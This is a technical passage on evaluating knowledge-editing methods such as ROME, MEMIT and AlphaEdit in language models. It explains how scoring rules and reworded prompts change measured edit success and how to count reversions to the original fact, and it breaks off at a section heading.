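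A milder form of the leak comes from the design of an editor. ROME computes its key using short random lead-ins, which resemble the unrelated sentences that the test puts before its paraphrases. When Meng and colleagues computed the key without lead-ins, the overall score, an average over edit prompts, paraphrases and neighbouring facts, fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Even if paraphrases accounted for the whole drop, ROME's success rate on them would have fallen from 96.4% to about 86%, still far above the 48.7% of constrained fine-tuning. The lead-ins therefore explain only part of ROME's advantage.

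*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) introduced FictBio, a dataset of realistic updates, such as a new chief executive or headquarters. New office-holders are invented people, so the model can't already associate them with the job. The dataset also includes rephrased questions and questions that combine the new fact with others. On Qwen3-32B, success fell from 90.3% on the original questions to 37.7% on the rephrased ones for ROME, from 91.2% to 61.7% for MEMIT and from 96.5% to 63.2% for AlphaEdit. Ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrased questions about the same facts scored 100% on both sets of questions.

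That perfect score may show that varied training wordings make an edit robust, or only that the test wordings resemble those used in training. To find out which, a tester needs rewordings from a source the editor never used. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on questions that require several steps of reasoning, which they rewrote into forms that differed from the training questions. Their own method scored 93.8% on the original questions and 94.1% on the rewritten ones, so it had not merely learned the question forms. Other recent datasets test for different effects. For example, FINE-KED, from *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), checks whether an edit disturbs other facts about the same subject.

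## How the scoring rule changes the measured result

After choosing the prompts, a tester has to decide what counts as a success. Editing researchers mostly use one of four scoring rules, none of which counts reversions directly. The same edited model can score above 95% on one rule and below 50% on another.

### The four rules

In the formulas below, q is the test prompt, o is the original answer, and o′ is the new answer, with tokens o′₁ to o′_T. All probabilities come from the edited model.

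The pairwise score checks which of the two complete answers is more probable:

success if P(o′ | q) > P(o | q), where P(a | q) = p(a₁ | q) · p(a₂ | q, a₁) · p(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) · …

No other answer enters the comparison, even if the model would be most likely to give a third one.

Token match under teacher forcing goes through the new answer one position at a time. At each position, the test feeds the model the correct tokens so far and checks whether its first choice is the next correct token:

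token match = (1/T) · Σₜ 1[o′ₜ = argmaxᵥ p(v | q, o′₁, …, o′ₜ₋₁)]

Here argmaxᵥ picks the most probable token, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model that gets three of four tokens right scores 75%.

Exact match in free generation lets the model write its own answer ŷ, usually by greedy decoding, and requires it to be identical to the new answer:

success if ŷ = o′, where ŷₜ = argmaxᵥ p(v | q, ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁)

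In free generation, the model continues from its own tokens, so a single wrong token can divert the rest of the answer, as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) points out. Under teacher forcing, it continues from the correct tokens, so an error at one position does not carry over to the next.

A model judge is a second language model that reads the question, the new answer and the edited model's text, and decides whether the text is correct:

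success if J(q, o′, ŷ) = 1

J depends on the judge and its instructions, so it has no formula. A judge can accept a correct answer that is worded differently, which exact match would reject.

### One model, four scores

Liu and colleagues explain some of these rules with an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token. Suppose that after "Where does Watts Humphrey work?" the edited model gives "MIT" a probability of 0.40, "Massachusetts" 0.30 and "Illinois" 0.20. "Institute" has a probability of 0.90 after "Massachusetts" and 0.50 after "Illinois", and "of Technology" is then nearly certain.

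The new answer, "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", has a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 and the original has 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, so the edit passes the pairwise test. Token match is 75%, because the model's top choice for the first token is "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts" but the other three tokens are right. In free generation the model writes "MIT", which fails exact match but which a judge accepts.

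If the probabilities of "MIT" and "Illinois" are swapped, greedy decoding gives "Illinois Institute of Technology", so the model has reverted. The original answer's probability rises to 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, which is still below 0.27.

| | "MIT" most probable | "Illinois" most probable |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | MIT | Illinois Institute of Technology |
| Pairwise score | Success | Success |
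| Token match, teacher forcing | 75% | 75% |
| Exact match | Failure | Failure |
| Model judge | Success | Failure |

Three of the four scores are the same whether the model answers correctly or reverts. The judge's verdict changes, but a judge given only the new answer would also have marked "Harvard" as a failure.

The pairwise score has two versions, which can disagree when the answers differ in length. Liu and colleagues multiply the token probabilities, as above. *FisherEdit* (2026) and *EngramEdit* (2026) average the log-probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. If the original answer had been the single token "Yale", with a probability of 0.40, the new four-token answer, with a probability of 0.27, would score lower under multiplication. Under averaging it would score higher, at 0.72 (the fourth root of 0.27), even though the model would still say "Yale".

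### Pairwise scores on CounterFact

Researchers still widely report the pairwise score on CounterFact. *FisherEdit* and *EngramEdit*, both from October 2026, use it, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls it the standard protocol. The score takes little compute because it needs no generated text, and it allows comparison with the earliest results.

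A pairwise comparison can reveal little about a model's actual answers, as a test of unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows. Liu and colleagues asked the model about CounterFact's neighbouring facts, for which the dataset's true answer should beat the edit's new answer. The model's free answer disagreed with the dataset for 49% of them. The pairwise comparison still counted 81.2% of these as correct, because the true answer only had to beat one false alternative.

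The pairwise score also rates a badly damaged model too highly. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* applied 10,000 edits to Llama-3 with MEMIT. The edited model scored 0.08% on zsRE, where success required the new answer to be the model's first choice. It scored 62.3% on CounterFact under the pairwise score, compared with 7.0% for the unedited model. A model that ignores the question should prefer each answer about half the time, so much of the 62.3% may be due to chance. The two results also come from different datasets, but *ALOE* (2026) scored CounterFact by exact match and found that MEMIT lost almost all its successes on two Llama models within 1,301 edits.

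Like *ALOE*, *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) drops the pairwise score. For rigour, it uses the share of first-choice answers on both CounterFact and zsRE. *Moir* (2026) reports both the pairwise score and token match. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses free generation and a judge. Success rates on CounterFact are therefore comparable only if they come from the same scoring rule. A pairwise success also does not show how often the original answer would appear under random sampling.

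### Three rules on the same edited models

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, scored the same edited models in several ways. They edited 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit and two newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit. These are the success rates on the edit prompts:

| Success (%) | Teacher forcing | Exact match | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
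| Unedited model | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

Under teacher forcing, the three editors score within seven points of each other, and the unedited model scores 45.7%. With the judge's scoring, AlphaEdit is more than 25 points ahead of the other two.

The judge gives AlphaEdit a higher score than exact match does, as expected, since it can accept synonyms. It gives RLEdit a score almost 14 points lower than exact match does, which is odd, because a judge should accept any answer that matches the target exactly. The two rules may have covered different amounts of text, and an answer can match the target at the start but go wrong later. Gu and colleagues note that most targets have fewer than five tokens, whereas tests with a judge often let the model write up to 512.

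### From 96% to 38.5%

Yang and colleagues investigated why edits that look almost perfect in papers do much worse on ordinary questions. They tested six editors (FT-M, MEND, a corrected version of ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE) on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, except for MEND on Llama-3-8b, which MEND's design does not support. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The facts came from 10,000 zsRE records, 10,000 CounterFact records and the QAEdit questions that each model got wrong before editing (between 10,213 and 12,715 per model).

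Every edit was scored with two tests. The conventional test gives the model the bare question, uses teacher forcing, stops at the length of the new answer and reports token match. The realistic test puts the instruction "Please answer the question" before the question and lets the model write freely until it produces a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker. GPT-4o-mini then judges the whole text as correct or incorrect.

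The study's best-known figure, a success rate of 38.5%, is for Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit:

| Success on edit prompts (%) | Conventional test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| Average | 96.8 | 38.5 |

Both columns use the same edits to the same facts, so the whole drop comes from the change of test. Success also fell steeply on zsRE and CounterFact, so QAEdit isn't unusually hard. The average depends heavily on GRACE and WISE, which add a separate memory to the model, and would be 52.0% without them. Both methods score above ROME on the conventional test but far below it on the realistic one.

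### Where the score drops

To find the causes, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 random QAEdit questions. The results for ROME were:

| Success with ROME (%) | Bare question | With task instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, token match | 98.5 | 93.0 |
| Free generation to the target's length, token match | 96.7 | 85.1 |
| Free generation to the target's length, judge | 95.4 | 78.3 |
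| Free generation until the model stops, judge | 47.8 | 55.6 |

With the bare question, teacher forcing adds less than two points to ROME's score and token match adds just over one. Almost all of the drop comes from the last step, in which the judge reads everything the model writes until the model stops. The model uses greedy decoding, so its first few tokens are the same with or without this step. So in at least 47.6% of all answers, the model began with text that the judge accepted, but what it wrote next made the judge reject the full answer.

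Yang and colleagues give three examples of such additions. In the first, a model asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" repeatedly. In the second, the model gave another correct name and then added an irrelevant sentence about boxing at the Olympics. In the third, it answered April 1st, as the edit required, but added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The judge's instructions explicitly mark repeated answers as incorrect. The model does not return to an original answer in any of the three examples.

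The 38.5% therefore doesn't measure how well edits resist reversion, and the other 61.5% is not a reversion rate. Most of ROME's largest drop comes from models that give the new answer but then keep generating text. With the task instruction and answers limited to the target's length, the judge rejected 21.7% of ROME's answers. If it judged correctly, at most 21.7% opened with the original answer, but the actual share is unknown. QAEdit records contain the new answer but not the original one, so counting reversions on this benchmark requires first collecting the original answers from the unedited model.

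The stopping rule can also overstate an edit's success. Because a full stop ends the answer, a model that writes "English. Actually, it was French." gets credit for "English". A test for reversion should let the model continue for at least a few sentences.

### The effect of a task instruction

Adding a short instruction before the question lowers ROME's score under teacher forcing from 98.5% to 93.0%, and GRACE's from 99.8% to 41.2%. In Gu and colleagues' test, unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.7% under teacher forcing on zsRE, so 41.2% may be roughly what the model would score on QAEdit without any edit.

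Yang and colleagues attribute the decline of GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong information after a correct answer. That fits WISE, whose score with the instruction falls from 48.2% when answers are cut to the target's length to 10.8% when the model stops by itself. But the judge accepted only 0.3% of GRACE's answers even at the target's length, so later text can't be the main cause of its poor results. More likely, the instruction changes the model's internal state so much that GRACE no longer matches the prompt to the stored edit. The unedited weights would then produce the answer, and many of these failures would be true reversions. The judge's binary verdicts don't show whether this happened.

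For ROME, the instruction lowers the score in the first three rows of the table but raises it from 47.8% to 55.6% in the last, apparently because it helps the model stop. A tester who compares only the final scores would conclude that the instruction makes ROME's edits more secure, even though fewer answers start correctly.

### When the realistic test is easier

The conventional test does not always give the higher score. On CounterFact's paraphrases, where token match averaged only 40.5%, five of the 17 combinations of editor and model did better on the realistic test:

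| CounterFact paraphrases, success (%) | Conventional test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b, ROME | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| Mistral-7b, MEMIT | 53.9 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3-8b, FT-M | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3-8b, ROME | 42.2 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3-8b, MEMIT | 51.6 | 55.7 |

Yang and colleagues don't explain this, but it is probably due to the form of the prompts and answers. Many CounterFact answers are a single word, so teacher forcing has few later tokens to help with. If a model continues "Danielle Darrieux, a native" with "speaker of English", token match gives no credit because "speaker" is not "English", while a judge can accept the whole phrase. No fixed correction would therefore convert a published teacher-forcing score into a realistic one.

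Meng and colleagues reported a pairwise success rate of 96.4% for ROME on CounterFact's paraphrases in GPT-2 XL, whereas token match gives between 42% and 47% in the three newer models. The models and the version of ROME also differ, but the difference in scoring rules probably accounts for much of the gap.

### Scores after many edits

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another in the same model. Average success on the realistic test fell to 9.3%. FT-M scored highest at 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. When they edited 100 facts in five batches with MEMIT, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added later batches. No batch size they tried reached 30% success after 1,000 edits.

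These losses look more like damage than reversion. Success on unrelated questions averaged 21.3% in the realistic test, although it had mostly stayed above 80% after single edits. GRACE was the exception, with perfect scores on unrelated questions and about 2% on the edited ones, again as expected if its edits rarely took effect.

### Recording the new and the original answer separately

A test for reversion should let the model write freely and keep the full text. For each text, the tester then answers three questions. Does it give the new answer? Does it give the original answer? Is it usable as an answer at all? Together these determine which of the four outcomes applies. For the Darrieux edit from French to English, some typical cases would be:

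| Model's answer | New answer given | Original answer given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "English, not French." | Yes | No | New answer |
| "English. She was born in 1820." | Yes | No | New answer |
| "English, although at home she spoke French." | Yes | Yes | Both |
| "English. Actually, it was French." | No, withdrawn | Yes | Original answer |
| "Italian." | No | No | Other failure |
| "English English English English" | Unusable | Unusable | Other failure |

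The wrong birth year in the second answer does not count as reversion, because it concerns a different fact. Yang and colleagues' judge might well reject that answer, which is reasonable for measuring overall quality but not reversion. The tester can record such errors and failures to stop in a separate column.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer from a MEMIT-edited model that started from the new fact, withdrew it and then relied on the old one. The answer scored 0 out of 5. The paper's scale partly separates the possible outcomes: an answer that mixes the old and new facts gets 3, one unrelated to either gets 1, and one based on the old fact gets 0. Labels are more useful than points, however, because an empty answer also gets 0 and averaging the scores hides the differences between outcomes. An average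 of 2.5 could come from a model that always wavers, or from one that is right half the time and reverts the other half.

Testers need to decide in advance how to score answers that name both the original and the edited object. The safest approach is to report two reversion rates, one that counts only answers naming the original object alone and one that also counts answers naming both. If the edit was meant to delete a fact, the second rate is the relevant one.

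### Aliases and partial answers

The tester should list accepted names for both the new answer and the original before running the test. Researchers are more likely to do this for the new answer, because ordinary success rates depend on recognizing it. If the list includes "MIT" for the new answer but lacks "Illinois Tech" for the original, the program will record replies of "Illinois Tech" as other failures instead of reversions. A reader or a judge needs to settle ambiguous short forms such as "IIT", which can also mean an Indian Institute of Technology.

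The scoring rule also determines how specific an answer must be. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), which uses a judge to check what unedited models know, accepts "the Indian subcontinent" for India in a question about a snack. Its judge reads the prompt and continuation together and considers only the requested fact. If the text breaks off mid-sentence, the judge may credit a fact already stated but must not guess the rest.

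### Errors by the judge

*SAKE* (2025), a benchmark for editing models that process audio, automatically accepts exact matches and rejects empty outputs, and sends only the remaining answers to a judge, GPT-5 mini. People agreed with the judge's decisions on correctness in 207 of 210 samples (98.57%). That is accurate enough to measure a success rate of 60%, but errors in 1.4% of answers could badly distort a reversion rate as low as the 2.2% that Ma and colleagues found for ROME on CounterFact's paraphrases.

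A tester can correct for such errors by labelling a sample of answers by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for accuracy, using the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the same method works for reversion. Let q₁ be the share of true reversions that the judge recognises, q₀ the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone, and r the reversion rate it reports. The true rate θ then satisfies r = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), so

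θ = (r + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

A judge that labels 5% of answers as reversions may be overstating the true rate. If it catches 90% of true reversions and wrongly labels 2% of other answers as reversions, the corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 3.4%. About two in five of the reported reversions would be false alarms.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when the labelled sample is small and can be biased when the sample is unrepresentative. The sample should therefore come from the edited models and question formats in the test. It also needs enough reversions to estimate q₁ well. At a true rate of 3.4%, 200 random answers would contain only about seven, which is too few. When the judge reports few reversions, it is more practical to read all of them by hand, along with a random sample of the remaining answers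 to look for any it missed.

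## Rewording the prompt and asking an open question

The standard paraphrase sets always use the subject's full name and rarely turn a statement into a question, so a tester has to write some further rewordings. For the Darrieux edit, they could look like this:

| Type | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded statement | Danielle Darrieux's first language was | It asks for her mother tongue, not for any language she spoke |
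| Fill-in-the-blank | Danielle Darrieux spoke ____ before she learned any other language. | Nothing else in the sentence points to French |
| Pronoun | Danielle Darrieux was an actress. Her mother tongue is | "Her" can only mean Darrieux |
| Other name | The mother tongue of the actress Darrieux is | The unedited model knows who this is |
| Open question | What was Danielle Darrieux's first language? | Only one answer is correct |

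### Writing and checking the rewordings

A language model can write most of these prompts. Gao and colleagues gave one a list of the questions they had edited and told it to write three new versions of each, changing the words or sentence structure but not the fact requested. If there are only a few edits, people who know the subject can write the prompts, as Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues suggest in their work on the editor *SAKE* (unrelated to the audio benchmark of the same name). They also add prompts about the consequences of an edit, such as "The son of the US president is" after a change of president. Those belong in a separate test, because a model can fail them and still name the new president correctly.

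Paraphrasing models sometimes change a prompt's meaning. If the reworded prompt asks for the language of Darrieux's films instead of her mother tongue, "French" is a correct answer and not a reversion. To check for this, a tester can give a separate, unedited model the invented sentence "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was Swahili" and have it answer the reworded prompt from that sentence alone. If it doesn't answer "Swahili", the prompt probably asks for a different fact. Swahili works better than French, which the model might give from memory.

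The unedited model then has to answer every reworded prompt as a control, because rewording alone can make it fail. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), an unedited Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 247 short factual questions in their original wording. It got 34.0% of them wrong after one rewording that kept the meaning, and 73.7% wrong at least once across five. In a similar test on Qwen2.5-3B, the rewordings that caused failures were about as long and as complex as the harmless ones, so a tester can't use either to pick them out in advance. These figures are also a reason to drop only the prompts the model fails instead of whole facts, since requiring the original answer to all five rewordings would leave only about a quarter of the facts.

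A second control is to negate the prompt. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues edited models with a statement or its negation and then tested them with both. The models gave the new answer almost as often when the test prompt contradicted the edit prompt as when the two agreed. If a model answers "English" to both "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not", its high score on paraphrases may mean only that her name now triggers the word "English".

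### Why rewording can undo a weight edit

ROME stores the new answer under a key k, the vector at the last token of the subject's name. A reworded prompt usually produces a somewhat different key, k′. Multiplying k′ by the edited matrix from ROME's formula gives

W′k′ = Wk′ + β(v − Wk), where β = (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The first term is what the unedited layer would return, and the second is a fraction β of the change made by the edit. For the key used in the edit, β is 1. If β is small, the layer returns almost the same output as before the edit. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Keys to Robust Edits* that such an edit adds to the old knowledge rather than replacing it.

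In an invented example, "French" leads "English" by 3 points before the edit, in the scores the model converts into probabilities. The full change shifts the difference by 5 points, so "English" leads by 2 on the edit prompt. If the effect is proportional to β, "English" leads only when β is above 0.6. At 0.3, "French" leads by 1.5 points and the model reverts. In a real model, the later layers make the effect only roughly proportional, and a half-strength change may also raise a third answer above both.

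Yan and colleagues measured β for 100 CounterFact facts in Llama-2. β generally fell from 1 to below 0.4 when they used another name for the subject or shuffled the tokens of its name, and was sometimes no higher than for a random key. When they kept the name but put long unrelated text before it, β was between 0.2 and 0.9.

Words after the name have no such effect, because most language models process text from left to right, so the key can't depend on what comes later. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) uses "Tim Cook, who is employed by" as a paraphrase of "Tim Cook, who works for". Both prompts produce the same key at "Cook", so the full change applies to both. If the edit fails on the paraphrase, the failure must happen later, when the model selects the employer from everything it has retrieved about Cook.

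Diffusion language models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found that the first layer of such a model mixes the wording of the relation into the vector at the subject's name, so any rewording changes the key. In the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, paraphrases received about 0.6 of the change. When they computed the edit from many partly hidden versions of the statement, this fraction stayed the same, but the new answer's lead over the original on paraphrases more than doubled. The stored value therefore has to suit different wordings, even when the keys match well.

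Fine-tuning can also tie a fact to the words before it, even though it doesn't store the fact under a single key. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examined models trained on whole passages to predict the next token. The models answered questions about facts late in a passage less accurately than questions about early ones. Putting the preceding text before the question restored their recall.

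Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, examined the internals of GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B after successful edits with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE. In all four, the middle layers suppressed the original answer, while attention in the middle and late layers promoted the new one. This fits Ma and colleagues' conclusion that editing suppresses the original answer without erasing it. The original can come back whenever a rewording weakens the suppression.

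### Reworded statements

Ma and colleagues counted reversion separately from success on reworded prompts. They made one edit at a time in Llama-2-7B-chat and searched the model's answers for the new and the original object. These are their results for 2,000 CounterFact facts, with no other text before the question (in %):

| Editor | Edit prompt, new answer | Paraphrase, new answer | Paraphrase, original answer | Fill-in-the-blank, new answer | Fill-in-the-blank, original answer |
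|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 2.3 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 1.0 | 47.2 |
| MEND | 55.6 | 9.6 | 26.5 | 2.5 | 45.3 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 74.7 | 2.2 | 66.7 | 8.1 |
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 78.2 | 2.0 | 73.4 | 5.5 |
| SERAC | 100.0 | 97.9 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 28.6 |
| IKE | 99.7 | 98.0 | 1.3 | 97.8 | 16.8 |

When a ROME edit fails on a paraphrased prompt, the model usually does not revert to the original answer. The new answer was missing from 25.3% of the outputs and the original appeared in at most 2.2%, so at least 23.1% contained neither. The benchmark's awkward templates probably caused some of these failures.

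The table has no row for the unedited model, but KN, an editor that changes individual neurons, can stand in for it. KN almost never got the model to give the new answer here, so the model probably still answered much as it did before. It gave the original answer to 32.8% of the paraphrases, close to the unedited model's 31.8% on the edit prompts. If only about a third of the paraphrases could elicit the original answer at all, ROME's 2.2% is roughly 7% of the possible reversions, and MEND's 26.5% is about 80%.

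SERAC's two figures add up to 107.7%, so at least 7.7% of its answers contained both the original and the new object. The new object appeared in 97.9% of answers, so at most 2.1% were clean reversions, which contain the original object without the new one.

Fine-tuning also reverted more often than ROME at a similar success rate. In a smaller test of 1,000 facts, the fine-tuning method FT-M gave the new answer to every edit prompt, but to only 70.5% of paraphrases, and it gave the original answer to 7.2%. ROME's results changed little on a larger model, Llama-2-13B, where it gave the new answer to 73.0% of paraphrases and the original to 2.4%.

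CounterFact's edits are deliberately false, so Ma and colleagues also tested edits to GPT-J that reflect real changes in the world between April 2021 and April 2023. ROME's success on paraphrases was again about 74%, but its reversion rate was 9.4%, about four times the 2.2% on CounterFact. The model and the wording of the prompts also differed between the two tests, so this doesn't show that true updates revert more easily. It does suggest that the CounterFact rate isn't a reliable guide for updating outdated facts.

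Most results for newer models don't include a count of reversions. *ALOE* edited 839 CounterFact facts in the same model and required the output to match the new answer exactly. With ROME, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer on 97.9% of the edit prompts but only 57.1% of the rewordings. AlphaEdit did better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 98.2% on the edit prompts and 81.3% on the rewordings, but only 32.5% of the answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same. Some of its success on rewordings may therefore come from edits that affect too many prompts.

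*ALOE* also proposes its own editor, which adds the new answer only when a gate inside the model opens. On a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), the gate averaged 0.860 on the edit prompts and 0.057 on rewordings. When the gate stays closed, the layer works as it did before the edit, so many of the failures on rewordings are probably true reversions, though exact match with the new answer can't confirm this.

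### Fill-in-the-blank prompts

A fill-in-the-blank prompt can include text after the object. Ma and colleagues had another language model, Vicuna-33B, expand each edit prompt into a longer sentence that still contained the original answer, and then replaced that answer with a blank. One of their edits changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian. In the new prompt, the dictionary "utilizes the __ language as its primary mode of communication", and the rest of the sentence describes how this makes its knowledge available to many speakers. The prompt begins with an instruction to fill in the blank and a solved example about a guitarist.

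Compared with the edit prompt, this prompt moves the object, adds an instruction and an example, and pads the sentence with extra claims. To find out which of these changes matters, a tester can put the same instruction and example before an ordinary completion prompt, and can also try a short sentence with a blank.

The method may also raise the reversion rate artificially, because Vicuna had the original answer in its input and could add details that fit it. For example, "Growing up in Bordeaux, Danielle Darrieux spoke ____ at home" points to French without naming it. Giving the paraphrasing model a neutral placeholder such as "[LANGUAGE]" in place of the answer is safer.

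ROME's success rate fell from 74.7% on paraphrases to 66.7% on reworded open questions, and its reversion rate rose from 2.2% to 8.1%. Part of the rise comes from the question format, since the model edited with KN also gave the original answer more often, in 47.2% of cases. But as a share of the reversions that were possible, ROME's rate still rose from about 7% to 17%. ROME still failed more often by naming neither object, in at least 25.2% of answers. FT-M reverted more often than ROME, in 15.6% of cases, and succeeded in 61.6%.

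MEND's figures are now almost the same as KN's, which suggests that little of the edit's effect remained. SERAC fell from 97.9% to 1.4% because its classifier did not recognise these prompts as questions about the edited fact. The unedited model should then have answered them, giving a reversion rate near 47%, but the actual rate was 28.6%. SERAC's small second model may have answered some of the prompts incorrectly.

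IKE is the clearest example of a method whose outputs can contain both answers. The new answer appeared in 97.8% of its outputs and the original in 16.8%. These add up to 114.6%, so at least 14.6% of outputs contained both. Only 2.2% lacked the new answer, so at most 2.2% could have given the original answer alone. But if the edit was meant to hide the original answer, it failed in about one output in six.

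*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* uses a stricter rule for such cases, counting an edit as successful only if the first 50 tokens of the output include the new answer and exclude the original. A rule like this would lower the success rate on the same IKE outputs from 97.8% to between 81.0% and 83.2%. It would also reject "English, not French".

Reversion did not rise in every model. On the real-world changes in GPT-J, ROME's success halved from 73.9% on paraphrases to 37.0% on fill-in-the-blank prompts, and reversion also fell, from 9.4% to 4.9%. GPT-J has no training in following instructions, so it may have filled the blanks badly. For such a model, a lower reversion rate on this format doesn't mean that the edit held better.

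### Other names and pronouns for the subject

A different name directly changes the token at which ROME and MEMIT look up the new answer. Yan and colleagues tested this on 400 facts from each of two benchmarks, with ten other names per subject from GPT-4o-mini, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". They kept only facts that the unedited model had answered correctly, made one edit at a time and counted a success when the new answer was the most probable one:

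| Success (%) | CounterFact, edit prompt | CounterFact, other names | zsRE, edit prompt | zsRE, other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 100 | 62 | 92 | 44 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 99 | 73 | 89 | 54 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 100 | 71 | 97 | 50 |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 100 | 83 | 94 | 61 |
| Qwen2-7B, ROME | 100 | 63 | 98 | 55 |
| Qwen2-7B, MEMIT | 100 | 75 | 95 | 64 |

MEMIT did better than ROME in every comparison, by 9 to 12 points. On Llama-2, two later variants of ROME, R-ROME and EMMET, scored about the same as ROME on CounterFact, but EMMET reached only 33% on zsRE. Changing only the name lowered scores roughly as much as rewording the rest of the prompt. On CounterFact paraphrases that kept the usual name, ROME reached 64% on Llama-2.

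Shuffling the tokens of the name, so that "Slovenia" becomes "ia Sloven", lowered ROME's success on Llama-2 to about 13% on CounterFact and 5% on zsRE. Real questions wouldn't contain such names, but the result confirms that the edit depends heavily on the exact key. Further support comes from Yan and colleagues, who trained a small added module to move the keys of other names closer to the stored one. This raised ROME's success from 62.6% to 75.5% on names that the module had not seen in training.

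These tests would be good for measuring reversion, because the models knew the original answers. But the researchers report reversion only with the main editing scores, where it is at most 2% without the added module. They don't report it for the other names. The remaining failures could be reversions or answers that are neither the original nor the edited one.

Cao and colleagues tested 120 edits to well-known subjects using other names for them. With Llama-2-7B, ROME's success rate fell from 99% on edit prompts to 73% on prompts with another name, MEMIT's from 98% to 79%, and IKE's from 93% to 5%. IKE's drop is surprising because it scored near-perfectly on paraphrases with the full name. One possible reason is that its prompt includes examples in which a fact about a similar subject stays the same. A model that doesn't connect the other name with the edited subject may follow those examples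 and give the original answer. Edits to well-known subjects also held less well in Ma and colleagues' analysis of popularity. These subjects tend to have more names, so a test of them should include several.

Some alternative names for the subject are unsuitable. "Darrieux" alone could mean someone else, and a description such as "the French actress Darrieux" hints at the original answer.

A pronoun needs an earlier sentence to refer to, so a test of pronouns always adds some context as well. To separate the two effects, the tester can keep the first sentence and change only the second:

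- Danielle Darrieux was an actress. Her mother tongue is
- Danielle Darrieux was an actress. Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is

If the model reverts to "French" only on the prompt with "Her", the pronoun is the likely cause. If it reverts on both prompts, the extra sentence may have been enough to cause it. Ma and colleagues used Vicuna-33B to choose their pronouns, but a person can easily check a small set, including whether each pronoun could refer to anyone else.

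### Open questions after an edit made as a statement

Many edits start from a statement, but people usually ask a model questions. Guo and colleagues used the QAEdit benchmark to test whether edits made from statements carry over to questions. They edited two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with a statement of each fact, then asked an open question that the model answered in its own words. They used 2,272 questions that the models had got completely wrong before the edit. The single-view editor adapts ROME to these models, and the multi-view version computes the edit from many partly hidden copies of the statement.

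| At least partly correct (%) | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, single-view | 26.2 | 23.3 |
| LLaDA-8B, multi-view | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| Dream-7B, single-view | 38.1 | 33.1 |
| Dream-7B, multi-view | 44.6 | 39.3 |

Even the best combination answered more than half of the original questions incorrectly. On CounterFact, where both the edit and the test are statements, the multi-view editor succeeded on more than 98% of the edit prompts in both models. The two benchmarks also differ in their facts and scoring, so the question form is not the only cause of this gap. Rewording the question lowered accuracy by only another 3 to 7 points, far less than the difference between the benchmarks.

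As in the earlier QAEdit tests, only the models' answers from before the edit could show which of the wrong answers were reversions.

Ordinary left-to-right models don't always lose so much. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, which also edits with statements and tests with questions, AlphaEdit's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell only from 60.4% to 51.4%.

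### Statements after an edit made as a question

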